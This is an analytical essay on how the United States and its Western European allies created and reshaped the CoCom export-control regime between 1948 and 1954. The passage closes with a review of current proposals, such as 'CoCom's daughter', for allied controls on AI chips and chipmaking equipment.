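# CoCom's founding, 1948–1954, as a precedent for allied export controls on AI chips

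## How the United States and Western Europe created CoCom, 1948–1950

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was an informal body in Paris through which the United States and its allies agreed, from 1950 to 1994, which goods to withhold from communist states. It comes up in debates about AI because the United States now restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and these restrictions achieve little if other supplier countries keep selling. The Jamestown Foundation, in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, therefore wants Washington to organise a new CoCom. Mastanduno (2025) treats the original as a warning, arguing that it failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union and strained American alliances, even though conditions then favoured cooperation more than they do now.

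### What Washington wanted in 1948

From 1945 to 1947 the United States kept its wartime export controls mainly because chemicals, raw materials and food were scarce, as Wallerstein and Snyder (1991) explain in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*. In 1948 the controls became an instrument of Cold War policy. From 1 March every American shipment to the Soviet Union and its satellites needed its own licence, whether or not the goods were scarce, and an interdepartmental committee began working out what to refuse.

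The Department of Commerce (1948) saw at once that American export controls could do little alone. It had neither the budget nor the staff to stop other countries from re-exporting American goods eastward. Britain and other countries had also signed trade agreements with the Soviet Union covering materials that the United States did not want its own exporters to sell there. The department thought the best protection against re-exports would be the navicert, a certificate that cleared a ship's cargo through a wartime blockade, but it called that procedure drastic. Its fallback was to address re-exports in the agreements that each European government would have to sign to receive Marshall Plan aid.

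The CIA, assessing a united Western embargo, found that West European exports to the Soviet bloc were small in dollar value but thought the kinds of goods involved were critical to industrialising the region. British or Italian firms might therefore supply whatever American firms withheld. The Randall Commission, a later official inquiry quoted in *Japan's Postwar Economy*, thought it had been obvious from the start that uncoordinated efforts would achieve little.

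In April 1948, Congress gave the US government leverage over Western European exports through section 117(d) of the *Foreign Assistance Act of 1948*, the law behind the Marshall Plan. The MP John Platts-Mills told the House of Commons that July that the section required the plan's Administrator to refuse a participating country commodities that would be used to make goods for delivery to a non-participating one (Hansard, 1948). The clause did not forbid Britain to sell anything, but a British factory that turned American copper into cable for Poland, for example, risked losing the copper.

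It was less clear which goods the American condition covered. Platts-Mills pointed out that the trade minister, Harold Wilson, had been seeking clarification for more than three months, and Wilson would say only that the government was in close touch with Washington. By March 1949, according to Hansard (1949), Wilson was acknowledging "numerous" contacts on the clause and saying that Britain would control additional goods "in the interests of national security". He was now presenting the American condition, at least in public, as a British decision.

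In August 1948 the State Department instructed representatives of the Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA), the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, to discuss East-West trade with each aid recipient separately. According to *Een politiek-economisch perspectief op België en de Koude Oorlog*, an archival study of Belgium and CoCom by De Ridder, Luyten and Kerremans, each government was to receive two lists. The 1A list covered goods to embargo, which were arms, ammunition, aircraft and other equipment that could add to Soviet "war potential". The 1B list covered goods to limit in quantity. Nuclear items were excluded from the talks. In a 1949 telegram, the State Department told its consul general in Peiping that many 1A items had direct military uses, while 1B consisted of capital goods that could serve several purposes. Most other American exports to Europe received a licence automatically.

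As an exception, the instructions for the 1B list called for an embargo on any item that embodied an important Western advance and could serve Eastern engineers as a prototype, since a single machine to copy could matter more than a hundred to use. This provision fits well with the view of the historians Mario Daniels and John Krige, who put the control of knowledge at the centre of Cold War export policy. *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024) examines that view from the British side.

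The State Department also wanted regular, detailed figures on each country's trade with the East. It conceded that the Europeans would probably restrict their exports only if the United States could show that it was not using the controls to gain a competitive advantage.

### Strategic embargo or economic warfare

How long such lists should be depends on the embargo's purpose. In *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'* (1991), the Norwegian historian Tor Egil Førland argues that CoCom's embargo was meant to weaken Soviet military capabilities. He does not consider it a sanction, because its makers never intended it to coerce Soviet leaders into behaving differently. He defines economic warfare as a continuum of policies that aim to weaken the economic base of an adversary's power. A strategic embargo restricts exports of strategic goods, and a government can use one either to wage economic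 warfare or just to control mainly military items.

Much of the argument between Washington and Western Europe was about which of those uses the lists should serve. Here, "strategic embargo" means withholding goods of direct military value while letting other trade continue, and "economic warfare" means trying to weaken the whole Soviet economy.

The narrow version has no natural limit. In the economic theory Førland describes, a good is strategic if the adversary needs it for its strategy and is relatively inefficient at producing it. Suppose Soviet factories can make precision bearings only slowly and at great expense. Then an imported bearing frees workers and machines to make tanks, even if the bearing itself ends up in a tractor. Førland adds that the good must contribute to military potential "directly or indirectly", but "indirectly" covers a great many goods. In both world wars, governments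 that set out to control contraband ended up embargoing almost everything, since very few commodities are irrelevant to a war effort.

The prevailing Western view was that the Kremlin was bent on aggressive expansion. If that was right, the logical policy was to stop trading with Eastern Europe. Førland thinks West European governments held back probably because they feared the political and economic repercussions.

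In October 1949 the American embassy in Moscow urged Washington to lead the West in a long-range programme of increasing restrictions on trade with Soviet areas. In a 1950 memorandum, the State Department summed up the aim as "lessening and destroying Soviet aggressive economic potential". The embassy also wanted tighter controls on Soviet dollar earnings and fewer American imports of non-essential Soviet goods. Neither of these measures would have kept weapons from the Soviet Union, so they make sense only as economic warfare.

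In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling offered a definition under which controls should reduce another country's military strength by enough to justify the losses to the country that imposes them, including losses to its own military strength. AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* has since brought that definition into the debate about technology controls. Western European governments, which were still rebuilding after the war and had too few dollars to pay for imports, could agree with Washington about Soviet intentions and still disagree about whether controls were worth those losses.

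### Seven governments meet without the Americans

European officials began conferring before all of them had the lists. On 23 October 1948, senior representatives of France, Britain, Sweden, the Netherlands and Belgium met privately. According to De Ridder and colleagues, all of them worried that the American approach would endanger normal commercial relations with the East. They agreed to recommend a coordinated response to the campaign that the ECA was conducting one capital at a time. They also wanted to keep the subject separate from the Marshall Plan so that opponents of the aid could not use it to attack the plan. Hervé Alphand of France agreed to collect reports of what the Americans were requesting in each country.

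Britain, meanwhile, was writing its own list. On 24 January 1949 Siegbert (1949), deputy chief of the ECA's mission in London, telegraphed the American embassy in Paris that the British list covered 101 of the 161 items on the American 1A list, or about 63 percent. British officials were either still studying the other 60 or not recommending them to the Cabinet.

Siegbert also passed on a British account of a meeting in Paris a week earlier, on 17 January. The French had called it at Britain's suggestion, and Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland also attended. The French left the Americans out because they thought the others would speak less freely with the Americans present. The British handed round their draft list and urged everyone to treat the 1A goods as a matter of common as well as national security.

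The British sorted the reactions into three kinds. France and some others agreed that each country should settle its own 1A list in consultation with the United States. Another group preferred to treat the American list as information and guidance, with no further talks and no promise to control everything on it. The rest were very cautious and made no commitments. The Italian delegate was "almost inaudible" and spoke only about Italy's recent trade agreement with the Soviet Union, although the Italian government had told the Americans the previous autumn that it would cooperate fully.

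The governments generally wanted to act discreetly so that the Soviet bloc would not see the controls as a declaration of economic warfare. But the Poles already knew about the list and, according to the British, had practically asked for a copy during trade negotiations.

The same worry led the British Foreign Office to insist that the published order not hint at discrimination against the East. But the ministries that would have to administer the order were unwilling to examine licence applications for the whole world. Their solution, which singled out the East without naming it, was to require a licence for every destination and, at the same time or soon afterwards, issue open licences for the Commonwealth, the Western Hemisphere and the Marshall Plan countries.

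Britain now asked for more time before publishing its list and gave Siegbert three reasons. If it consulted first, the other countries' lists might be more uniform. Publishing immediately would limit what the ECA could negotiate elsewhere, because the British list was shorter than the American one. Publishing first could also hurt Britain in its own trade talks with Eastern countries. Siegbert thought that a delay of up to four weeks might help, but that anything longer would only encourage foot-dragging.

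The British were anxious that Washington should not see the consultations as a delaying tactic, and Siegbert was inclined to believe that they were not stalling. But De Ridder and colleagues, drawing on a letter that the Belgian representative wrote on the day of the Paris meeting, describe a common European intention to delay the Americans with legal, technical and practical objections and so avoid binding commitments. Only Sweden and Switzerland openly questioned whether security could justify discrimination in trade at all. Britain was probably both leading and stalling. It did want a common list, but one that Europeans had written at a pace they could accept.

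In March 1949 the Belgian government asked the United States for compensation in return for its cooperation, because it expected to lose 10 percent of its exports to Eastern Europe. The request puzzled the other Europeans and embarrassed Belgium's own representative, who thought countries should not haggle over collective security. When Belgian officials met the ECA that September, they called an earlier understanding about the 1A list "a misunderstanding", and the irritated Americans compared the previous months of talks to shadow-boxing. Within a week Belgium accepted the principle of the American policy but added that "certain compensations" would be desirable.

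### A committee without a treaty

These contacts became an institution in November 1949, when a Consultative Group met for the first time at the French foreign ministry. Alphand chaired the meeting, which brought together delegates from nine European countries, the United States and Canada. In January 1950 the group passed the practical work to a Coordinating Committee, CoCom. Ministers or their personal representatives would meet occasionally in the Consultative Group to set policy, while diplomats and technical specialists in CoCom drew up the lists and handled daily business.

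The demand for CoCom came from the United States, and Wallerstein and Snyder trace the organization to the mission on which President Truman sent Averell Harriman to enlist the allies in Europe. But its form owed more to the Anglo-French initiative of January, which had already produced a draft list, a French convener and a practice of meeting outside the Marshall Plan's institutions.

CoCom had almost no legal basis. There was no treaty or executive agreement, and CoCom could not punish anyone. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter that the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published in 1979, says it is doubtful that a written understanding ever existed and suggests that there was a "gentlemen's agreement" to follow licensing rules that the members adopted unanimously. Each government issued or refused export licences under its own law.

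Secrecy made this workable. According to the same chapter, publicity might have forced some members to withdraw, because of domestic pressure or because the controls conflicted with their laws. Hansard (1950) records that in April 1950, more than three months after CoCom started work, an MP asked whether Britain and the United States had reached any agreement on the types of goods that could go to the Soviet Union. The minister answered "No" and said that security controls were for His Majesty's Government to decide, though it kept in close touch with Washington and its main partners in Western Europe. The answer was misleading, but it was hard to call false because CoCom had no treaty.

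The Americans had their own reasons for keeping quiet. When the Soviet Union lifted its blockade of Berlin in May 1949, Magruder (1949), writing for the Department of the Army, told the American military governor in Germany to avoid a specific dispute over the 1A and 1B lists. The US government did not think the settlement required it to permit free trade, and it preferred not to argue the point.

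CoCom required unanimity because governments that had signed nothing could hardly let a majority decide what their firms might sell. Every member therefore had to agree before an item was added to the common list, and the United States kept a longer list of its own from the start. The rule also made items hard to remove, since any one member could block the change.

American aid held the arrangement together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's imports from and exports to Eastern Europe totaled about $1.8 billion. Put crudely, a government that had to choose between the two would choose the aid. Sweden and Switzerland, which had both taken part in the January 1949 talks, stayed out of CoCom to protect their neutrality but cooperated informally and somewhat unpredictably.

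CoCom sorted goods into three International Lists. List I held embargoed goods, and List II held goods limited in quantity. In June 1950 a senior Belgian official still described List III as a list of products awaiting a decision. It later covered goods that members could sell but had to monitor. The same official counted 150 products on List I, while one estimate in the 1979 chapter puts the embargo list at 86 items in November 1949. The difference may reflect rapid growth or different ways of counting, so there is good reason not to rely heavily on such totals.

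### One entry on the list: diesel engines

An early embargo list defined restricted diesel engines by horsepower and revolutions per minute (rpm), because a ban on all diesel engines would also have covered tractors and fishing boats. The list covered engines of 200 to 300 horsepower if they ran at 1,000 rpm or more. The threshold was 600 rpm for engines of 300 to 800 horsepower and 400 rpm for those above 800 horsepower.

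The entry bans the export of a 250-horsepower engine that runs at 1,200 rpm, but not one that runs at 800 rpm. A 500-horsepower engine is banned even at 800 rpm, because the more powerful class has a lower speed limit. The entry does not cover 190-horsepower engines at any speed.

The reasoning was probably that, for a given power, a faster engine is generally smaller and lighter, so it fits more easily into a tank or patrol boat, while slow, heavy engines suit power stations and cargo ships. A separate entry for marine diesels fits this explanation, since it covered engines of 1,500 horsepower and over but exempted those running below 200 rpm, the kind used in freighters.

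The numerical limits were an imperfect substitute for a military judgement that customs officers could not make. An engine rated at 990 rpm is hardly less useful to an army than one rated at 1,000, and a manufacturer who wants the sale can build to just under the limit. Where the limit is set also affects which country's factories lose business, which helps to explain why the Consultative Group, a senior body, dealt with the 200-to-300-horsepower class itself, accepting it on 23 November 1949. The British had told Siegbert that, for a few items they could not define exactly enough, they might skip licences and make arrangements directly with manufacturers. Present-day chip controls also use numerical thresholds, for computing performance.

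### Førland's history of the embargo

The fullest study of these years is Førland's *Cold Economic Warfare* (2009), which grew out of a 1991 doctoral thesis. As De Ridder and colleagues point out, it rests on American and British archives, and Førland believed that Belgium's export control records from before 1960 were lost. The book is therefore likely to be stronger on the United States and Britain than on what the smaller members wanted. Some of the Belgian records have since turned up in the files of Belgium's economics ministry, and they are the source for the story of the demand for compensation.

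Førland's book examines how the allies made policy together when the United States wanted a more comprehensive embargo than Western Europe did, and how they settled that difference and then reopened it. De Ridder and colleagues read the book as showing that Britain was the decisive mediator in CoCom's creation. Førland divides the story into five periods. "Construction" (1948–1950) covers the American initiative, the European reaction and the founding of the committee. During "confrontation" (the rest of 1950), the allies faced what Førland calls a fundamental policy difference, and American officials fought among themselves. The Korean War and pressure from Congress and the Commerce Department lengthened the control lists during "conversion" (1950–1951) and "consolidation" (1951–1953). Britain set about shortening them during "contraction" (1953–1954).

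## How the embargo lists grew and were cut, 1950–1954

By early 1950 the American 1A list contained 167 items and the 1B list about 300 (Mastanduno, 1988, *Trade as a strategic weapon*). The allies were willing to embargo much of 1A but resisted embargoing 1B, which covered goods of general industrial use. Much of the bargaining over the next four years was about how far the embargo should extend to ordinary industrial goods.

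### The argument over trucks

In May 1950 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, met the French and British foreign ministers, Robert Schuman and Ernest Bevin, in Paris and London. One of his officials drafted an account of the trade talks for Acheson's use (Martin, 1950, *Discussion of East-West Trade at London Meetings*). Acheson told Schuman that the West had to concentrate on "reducing the potential of the USSR" as well as growing stronger. Schuman replied that France had already given up all deliveries of strategic value. He was more worried that strict controls would cut West Germany off from its natural markets in the East, and he gave trucks as an example of a "useless" restriction.

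Bevin thought the two governments largely agreed, and asked what the Americans wanted Britain to do. Acheson also brought up trucks. The experts could not agree on how much a ban would help security or how much trade would be lost, so he wanted ministers to make a political judgement. The British delegation then asked whether an embargo on so many 1B items amounted to a new policy of economic blockade or warfare. Acheson urged them to forget the labels and weigh, item by item, what each side gained from the trade. That was a sensible way to decide about trucks, but it also let Washington seek something close to economic warfare without asking its allies to accept it under that name.

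The three governments also disagreed about West Germany, whose trade they still supervised as occupying powers. Britain and France wanted to relax German controls to match those of other European countries. Acheson refused, arguing that the other countries should first consider raising theirs to the German and American level. Schuman and Bevin agreed to wait.

American officials knew that this trade mattered to Europe. Mastanduno notes that in 1948 they estimated Western Europe would need to import $5 billion to $6 billion of goods from Eastern Europe during the Marshall Plan, and to export about as much in return. Norway, Denmark and Belgium were also especially wary of the strategic risks of economic warfare, because they were exposed to a Soviet attack and Germany had overrun them only a few years earlier.

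### State against Commerce

The State, Commerce and Defense departments agreed on economic warfare as a strategy but not on how to treat the allies. In April 1950 Commerce and Defense officials, frustrated by slow progress in CoCom, suggested coercing them if talks at the highest level failed.

War broke out in Korea in June. On 24 August the National Security Council (NSC) gave American officials two instructions that proved hard to reconcile. They were to keep negotiating with Western Europe, but also to deny strategic American goods to any Western European country that shipped identical goods, or equivalent amounts, to Eastern Europe. On 18 September Commerce acted on the second instruction by deciding to refuse 1A goods to Western European countries unless they promised, within set time limits, not to send the same goods east, whether from their own factories or in transit. The order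 applied even to goods that CoCom was still discussing or whose quantities its members had already agreed to limit. American negotiators objected and Commerce postponed the order, but it kept holding most licences for Western Europe without a decision.

The State Department answered with the policy paper NSC 91, which Lay circulated to the council at the end of October (*East-West Trade*, 1950). The department accepted that the United States could refuse a shipment that would free other goods for the Soviet bloc. If American bearings allowed a French firm to send its own bearings to Poland, the effect was the same as shipping American bearings there. But if the French firm would have sold to Poland anyway, the department considered it "unjustified coercion" to refuse American goods to France in order to change French policy.

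The State Department's objections were mostly practical. Allied governments would not enforce an imposed agreement as vigorously as one they had chosen, and they would be less willing to help with NATO's defence or to put pressure on Sweden and Switzerland. Even if Washington disregarded allied goodwill, denying licences would affect only the goods that Europeans bought from the United States and could not stop European manufacturers from selling their own products to the East.

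State's plan still included pressure, but later and on fewer goods. After negotiations ended, Commerce would check whether each 1A item the allies had rejected belonged on the American list. The NSC or a committee would then decide whether the item was important enough to justify refusing it to allies. The United States would withhold licences only after a warning, and would restore them if the ally promised to embargo the item. For 1B goods, the ally had only to promise not to increase its shipments.

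The United States made a blunter threat to Sweden and Switzerland, which were outside the Consultative Group. It would ask the group's members to stop licensing List I goods to the two countries unless they promised not to pass the goods on to the Soviet bloc. If the group refused, the United States would act alone.

The Commerce Department's position moved further from the allies' as the Korean War went on. According to Dobson's study of the Truman administration's embargo policy, the department came to treat all goods as strategic and advocated a complete embargo whatever the economic cost to the West.

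### Korea lengthens the lists

In September 1950 the American, British and French foreign ministers met in New York and sent the dispute to three-way talks in London. The other members of the Consultative Group would see the result in Paris in November. This sequence gave Britain and France much more influence over the lists than the smaller members had.

Before the Korean War, Mastanduno notes, American officials struggled to persuade the allies to give rearmament priority. He links the war to a greater European willingness to consider economic warfare. The embargo list, List I, grew from an estimated 86 items in November 1949 to 270 in November 1951 and 285 in January 1952, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*.

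The State Department (1951) reported that when NATO governments discussed an embargo resolution in January 1951, Denmark accepted it in principle but feared losing key imports from the Soviet bloc. The Danes wanted a survey of each proposed embargo's net gain or loss before anyone acted, and they wanted the resolution kept out of the press.

The three International Lists allowed governments to compromise. A government could sell a List I item only if every member approved an exception. List II items had quotas, set in money or in units, and a government needed an exception only to exceed them. A country that could not accept an embargo on a machine could therefore agree to a quota, and one that could not accept a quota could agree to put the machine on List III and report its sales.

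The lists grew longer, but the allies had not adopted the American aim. The Commerce Department's *The Consultative Group* (1955) still found that members would control goods of direct military importance but did not generally accept controls on the industry behind the Soviet military effort. The United States submitted most proposals, and most other members supplied little or no intelligence or technical support. The Defense Department's *NATO, SEATO and the Economic Defense Program* (1955) criticized unanimity for usually producing a "lowest common denominator".

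### The Battle Act

Congress wanted to write the link between aid and export controls into law. In 1951 some senators proposed a rule that would have left the president no discretion. Mastanduno credits Senator John Sparkman with moving the Senate towards the milder Battle Act, which Representative Laurie Battle of Alabama had sponsored.

The act forbade American military, economic and financial aid to any country that knowingly permitted shipments of listed embargo goods to the Soviet bloc. If the goods were neither munitions nor atomic energy materials, the president could continue the aid when ending it would "clearly be detrimental to the security of the United States". This exception covered most of the goods the allies were arguing about.

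Presidents used their power to continue aid to countries that had knowingly permitted listed shipments. On 1 August 1953 Eisenhower told Congress that aid would continue to France, West Germany, Norway and Britain, according to *East-West Trade Trends*, a report by the Foreign Operations Administration, which ran American aid. Countries receiving aid had knowingly permitted about $15 million of listed shipments in 1952 and 1953, of which only $98 worth went to China. Commitments made before the lists took effect in January 1952 accounted for 74 percent of the $15 million. In the same two years, the non-communist world exported $2.7 billion in goods to the Soviet bloc.

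The United States never ended aid to any country under the Battle Act. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* explains that when CoCom approved an exception, the president could cite the approval as grounds for continuing aid, and Washington avoided a damaging quarrel. But the government reported the destination, product and value of each such case to Congress, and the prospect of publicity may have discouraged some sales. The small total of listed shipments could therefore mean either that the allies feared the law or that they mostly agreed with the embargo.

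### ChinCom and the China differential

China faced stricter controls than the Soviet Union because its troops were fighting the United States and its allies in Korea. According to Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*, an NSC paper had advised against severe restrictions in 1949, partly because they would push China towards Moscow. By December 1950 the United States had reversed this policy and imposed a complete embargo on China.

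In May 1951 the United Nations adopted a resolution calling for an embargo on China that named broad categories of goods. That July Britain drew up a more detailed list, which CoCom's members generally accepted. According to the official *List of Export Control Lists (U.S., U.K. and International)*, the British list included all of Lists I and II, most of List III and 35 additional categories. A European firm could therefore sell some goods to the Soviet Union, within a quota or under surveillance, that it could not sell to China at all. This gap was called the China differential. The United States went further than its allies and embargoed all trade with China.

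In 1952 the United States proposed a separate Far Eastern organisation alongside CoCom. Canada, France and Britain opposed it. As a compromise, Japan joined the Paris group, which set up ChinCom that November to run the controls on exports to China.

Washington feared that Japan would now relax its controls to the ChinCom level. According to Gray, a senior Japanese official agreed under "intense pressure" from the American defence secretary that Japan would follow the stricter American embargoes. Japan had more to lose than the Europeans did. Gray cites an American estimate that China had historically taken 18 percent of Japan's exports and supplied 25 percent of its imports.

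### Eisenhower, Churchill and the short list

Eisenhower's administration reviewed the controls in the spring and summer of 1953. It expected a long period of tension without general war, and it concluded that adding more goods to the lists was bringing diminishing returns. It decided to simplify the lists, drop less important items and put more effort into enforcement. Meanwhile, European factories now had surpluses to sell, American economic aid was falling, and the Korean truce of July 1953 encouraged businessmen to seek trade with the East.

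Churchill, again prime minister, wanted to cut the lists faster. He argued that trade could ease tension between East and West, and in early 1954 his government proposed a much shorter list. The CIA's *Summary of the NSC Discussion on the East-West Trade Problem* puts the proposed cut at 50 percent, compared with the 10 to 15 percent that American officials expected from their own review. Walter Bedell Smith, the under secretary of state, thought the British figure was a hard bargaining position and that negotiations might end at an acceptable 20 to 25 percent. Vice-President Nixon said that Congress would not accept what the British wanted. The commerce secretary was indignant that the British proposed to lift controls on nickel, which the United States was struggling to buy for its own stockpile.

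Eisenhower agreed to oppose the British plan but had doubts about the longer term. American lead producers were asking him every week to keep out foreign lead. He asked what would happen to the allies' surpluses if the United States would not buy them and would not let the allies sell them to the Soviet bloc.

Harold Stassen, the head of the Foreign Operations Administration, then negotiated in London. On 1 April he told the National Security Council (1954) that Churchill and Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden had helped him persuade Britain to accept an item-by-item review instead of an abrupt cut. The United States would have to drop controls on the less strategic items, and Britain and France would tighten controls on the rest. Eisenhower said they had better be "pretty generous". The State Department (1954) reported that later that month the Consultative Group largely accepted the American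 procedure, under which CoCom would review all three lists by category and make the cuts together.

Stassen and Peter Thorneycroft, the British trade minister, settled most of the remaining differences in Washington between 3 and 7 July. *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in France* (1954), a State Department telegram, sets out the terms. Any new items would go on the lists before or when the old ones came off. The date of the cuts would depend on events in Indochina and on progress with enforcement.

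Enforcement had two main gaps. Goods could leave a CoCom country for an approved destination and then be diverted east at a port on the way, so governments needed controls on goods in transit. A London merchant could also buy copper in one foreign country and sell it to Poland without bringing it into Britain, so ordinary export licensing did not cover the sale. Britain agreed to close this second gap with "transaction" controls, but the two governments secretly preferred to delay these controls and use them as leverage to get other members to control transit.

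They also compromised on most of the disputed goods. More than 40 went on the embargo list and only six came off the lists altogether. They put off a decision on metal rolling mills until December. For merchant ships, the plan CoCom was considering set a quota of 150,000 tons and a speed limit of 15 knots, and Britain suggested 200,000 tons and 16 knots. France would learn the details once the two governments had settled their position, and the other members would at first hear only general terms.

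On 26 July Thorneycroft told the Commons that the new lists would take effect on 16 August and that countries that had allowed free transit would now control it (Hansard, 1954). Official and scholarly counts of the change differ slightly, perhaps because of rounding and different counting methods.

| Source | List I, embargo | List II, quotas | List III, surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorneycroft, in Hansard | about 250 to 170 | 90 to 20 | 60 after the revision |
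| Commerce Department | about 260 to 170 | about 90 to 20 | about 100 to 60 |
| Mastanduno | 270 to 167 | 80 to 23 | 124 to 62 |

By Mastanduno's figures, the embargo list shrank by 38 percent and the three lists together by 47 percent. Both cuts were well above the 20 to 25 percent that Smith had thought acceptable. The British had proposed 50 percent, but it is unclear for which lists. Item counts are a rough guide to trade, as Thorneycroft warned when an MP asked about value, because CoCom had also redefined some of the goods that stayed under embargo. The United States then shortened its own list to make it "substantially comparable" with CoCom's.

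The cuts did not apply to China. The Joint Operating Committee's *Consolidation of International China Embargo List (ICEL)* (1954) shows that the China embargo combined a special list with both the old and the new International Lists, so goods that could now be sold to the Soviet Union were still embargoed for China. The CIA's director had already warned that China could get many of these goods through the Soviet Union on the Trans-Siberian Railway. Japan complained that the revision helped European exporters, who could now sell more to Eastern Europe, but left Japanese firms shut out of China, their natural market.

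### Why Europe went along

Gunnar Adler-Karlsson's *Western Economic Warfare* (1968) gave the simplest explanation for why the allies cooperated. *Swimming with the coelacanth* summarises his view as being that the United States pressed them into it by implicitly threatening to withhold aid. His best evidence is the amount of aid at stake and a law that provided for cutting it off. The Commerce Department wrote in 1955 that Marshall aid had made it easier for Europeans to follow American policy and had subdued their commercial interests without removing them. The United States never cut off aid, but this is only weak evidence against his view, since a threat that works need not be carried out.

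The timing is harder for Adler-Karlsson to explain. By his own figures, which *Multilateral Export Control Policy* reproduces, American aid to Western Europe fell from almost $6.3 billion in 1949 to less than $2.4 billion in 1952, while the embargo list more than tripled. When the lists shrank in 1954, aid was higher than in 1952. The growth of the lists fits the Korean War much better than it fits the amount of aid, and their contraction fits the truce.

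Mastanduno therefore has a good case for stressing Europe's changed view of the Soviet threat. He argues that the State Department's opposition to coercion ultimately defined American policy, citing the exceptions presidents granted and the agreement to shorten the lists in return for better enforcement. But American aid had also changed, and by 1953 more than two-thirds of it was military. A European government that feared the Soviet Union also needed American weapons, so its security interest and its dependence on Washington pushed it in the same direction.

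However, fear of the Soviet Union cannot explain why the Europeans restricted only some of their trade with the East, since by Førland's logic it should have led them to end that trade altogether. His history of the embargo gives more weight to politics within the alliance. The negotiations of 1954 are the best evidence for this reading, because Britain won a larger cut in the embargo lists than American officials had at first been willing to accept, and in exchange agreed to controls that Washington wanted.

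The documents suggest bargaining between unequal partners, at least where Britain and France were concerned. Most of them are American, and the State Department had reason to describe allied cooperation as voluntary, but the secret papers record real concessions. But among countries with less bargaining power, West Germany lived under controls that the occupying powers had set, Sweden and Switzerland faced a threat to their supplies, and Japan accepted stricter limits on its China trade than the Europeans did. In 1955 the Commerce Department predicted that Japan would demand looser China controls as soon as it saw a good opportunity, and that other members would support it. The China differential ended in 1957.

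## What advocates and critics of a new CoCom for chips draw from the old one

CoCom lasted until 1994, and most of the argument about reviving it concerns its last two decades. In the later 1950s and the 1960s, Washington generally deferred to allies who wanted short lists, and the narrow strategic embargo worked reasonably well, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025). During the détente of the 1970s, exceptions rose into the thousands each year. American policy tightened again after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. By 1988, with Mikhail Gorbachev in power, Congress was again cutting back the controls, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

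CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, including Russia but not China. They agree on a common list of arms and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. The founding document rules out directing the arrangement against "any state or group of states". Changing the list takes consensus, and Russia has blocked updates since 2022, according to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have important chip industries but do not belong, according to *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The paper also describes a problem much like one that worried the Commerce Department in 1948. When China set out to build a chip industry in the 1990s, Japanese, Dutch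 and German firms sold it sensitive equipment while American regulators were still discussing their own firms' licence applications.

Hardly anyone in this debate defends Wassenaar as an answer to China. They disagree about what should be added to it.

### The case for "CoCom's daughter"

*COCOM's daughter?* (2022) is the best-known proposal. It was written by Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, and Emily Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University. They wrote three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when the United States and its allies had just imposed joint controls on Russia and Belarus. Allied governments had long said their laws let them control little beyond weapons and the goods on existing international lists, but they had now changed those laws. Wolf and Weinstein wanted to build an institution before the habit of cooperation faded.

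Wolf and Weinstein's proposed regime would consist of "techno-democracies", meaning democracies in Europe and the Pacific that produce advanced technology. They left open which countries should form the first group. China and Russia would be the main targets, though not the only possible ones. The regime would take over work that Russia was obstructing elsewhere. It would also respond to China's drive for dominance in key technologies, make allied supply chains more resilient, stop the use of commercial technology to abuse human rights, and counter Chinese and Russian military use of civilian technology. Wassenaar would continue alongside it.

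They expected that trying to do all this at once would fail. The allies would first write down what they had already agreed about Russia, then adopt a charter, then quickly align their controls on sales to military users in countries under arms embargoes. Each member would need many more technical experts and the legal power to control exports to a named country. In return, members would trade more freely with one another, and most American controls on foreign-made goods would no longer apply to exports from their territory.

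Despite its name, the plan addresses human rights and supply chains, which were not part of CoCom's purpose. A regime that responds to China's economic dominance is also closer to economic warfare than to the strategic embargo that Western Europe accepted. Wolf and Weinstein say the regime must not become a tool of protectionism, but admit that the line will be hard to draw. They list which lessons to take from CoCom's structure as a question for further study.

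The idea had support in government. In June 2022, Export Compliance Daily's *New Export Control Regime Could Reduce Trade Tensions, Counter China, Professor Says* reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and her export control chief, Alan Estevez, were working on a new regime. Washington instead pursued unilateral controls and arrangements with small groups of allies. This may be partly because the allies' laws were never the only obstacle. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* finds that allies can generally impose some controls on advanced chips and equipment beyond the international lists, so their willingness to act and their capacity to enforce controls also matter. A charter would help governments that lack legal authority more than those that are unwilling to act.

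Ramon Marks, who wrote the Jamestown Foundation study, goes further and thinks it only a slight exaggeration to say that export controls, along with NATO, played the key role in the West's victory. His evidence is that Russia after 1989 looked to visitors like the America of the early 1950s. That shows how far the Soviet Union had fallen behind, but not that the embargo caused it.

Marks considers CoCom's broad controls impossible to repeat against China because Western economies are too closely tied to it. He wants the allies to agree instead on a set of technologies to withhold. He sees the lack of any joint means of enforcement as CoCom's main defect, and wants to fix it by letting American exporters sue anyone who evades the rules and recover three times their losses.

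Bown (2023) gives a reason to doubt this remedy in *The Return of Export Controls*. He observes, of the penalties Congress created for foreign firms in 1988, that the more severe the penalty, the less willing an ally will be to add a product to the list. Marks's lawsuits would probably have the same effect, because the Dutch government would know that a Dutch company might be sued in an American court over any machine it agreed to control.

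Bhandari (2024) proposes a gentler version in *COCOM 2.0*, valuing the old committee mainly as a place to consult. He would let chip firms attend as observers and comment on rules before governments issue them. He would also admit countries that make no chipmaking equipment but through which chips may reach China. Bhandari acknowledges that slow discussion gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

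### A smaller club for chipmaking equipment

Others would start with fewer countries and fewer goods. Tobin, a former National Security Council official, told an audience in 2022 that the United States should drop the formal regime model and work on each technology with the few countries that can make it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Wassenaar Can't Adapt to Modern Export Control Concerns, Former NSC Official Says* (2022).

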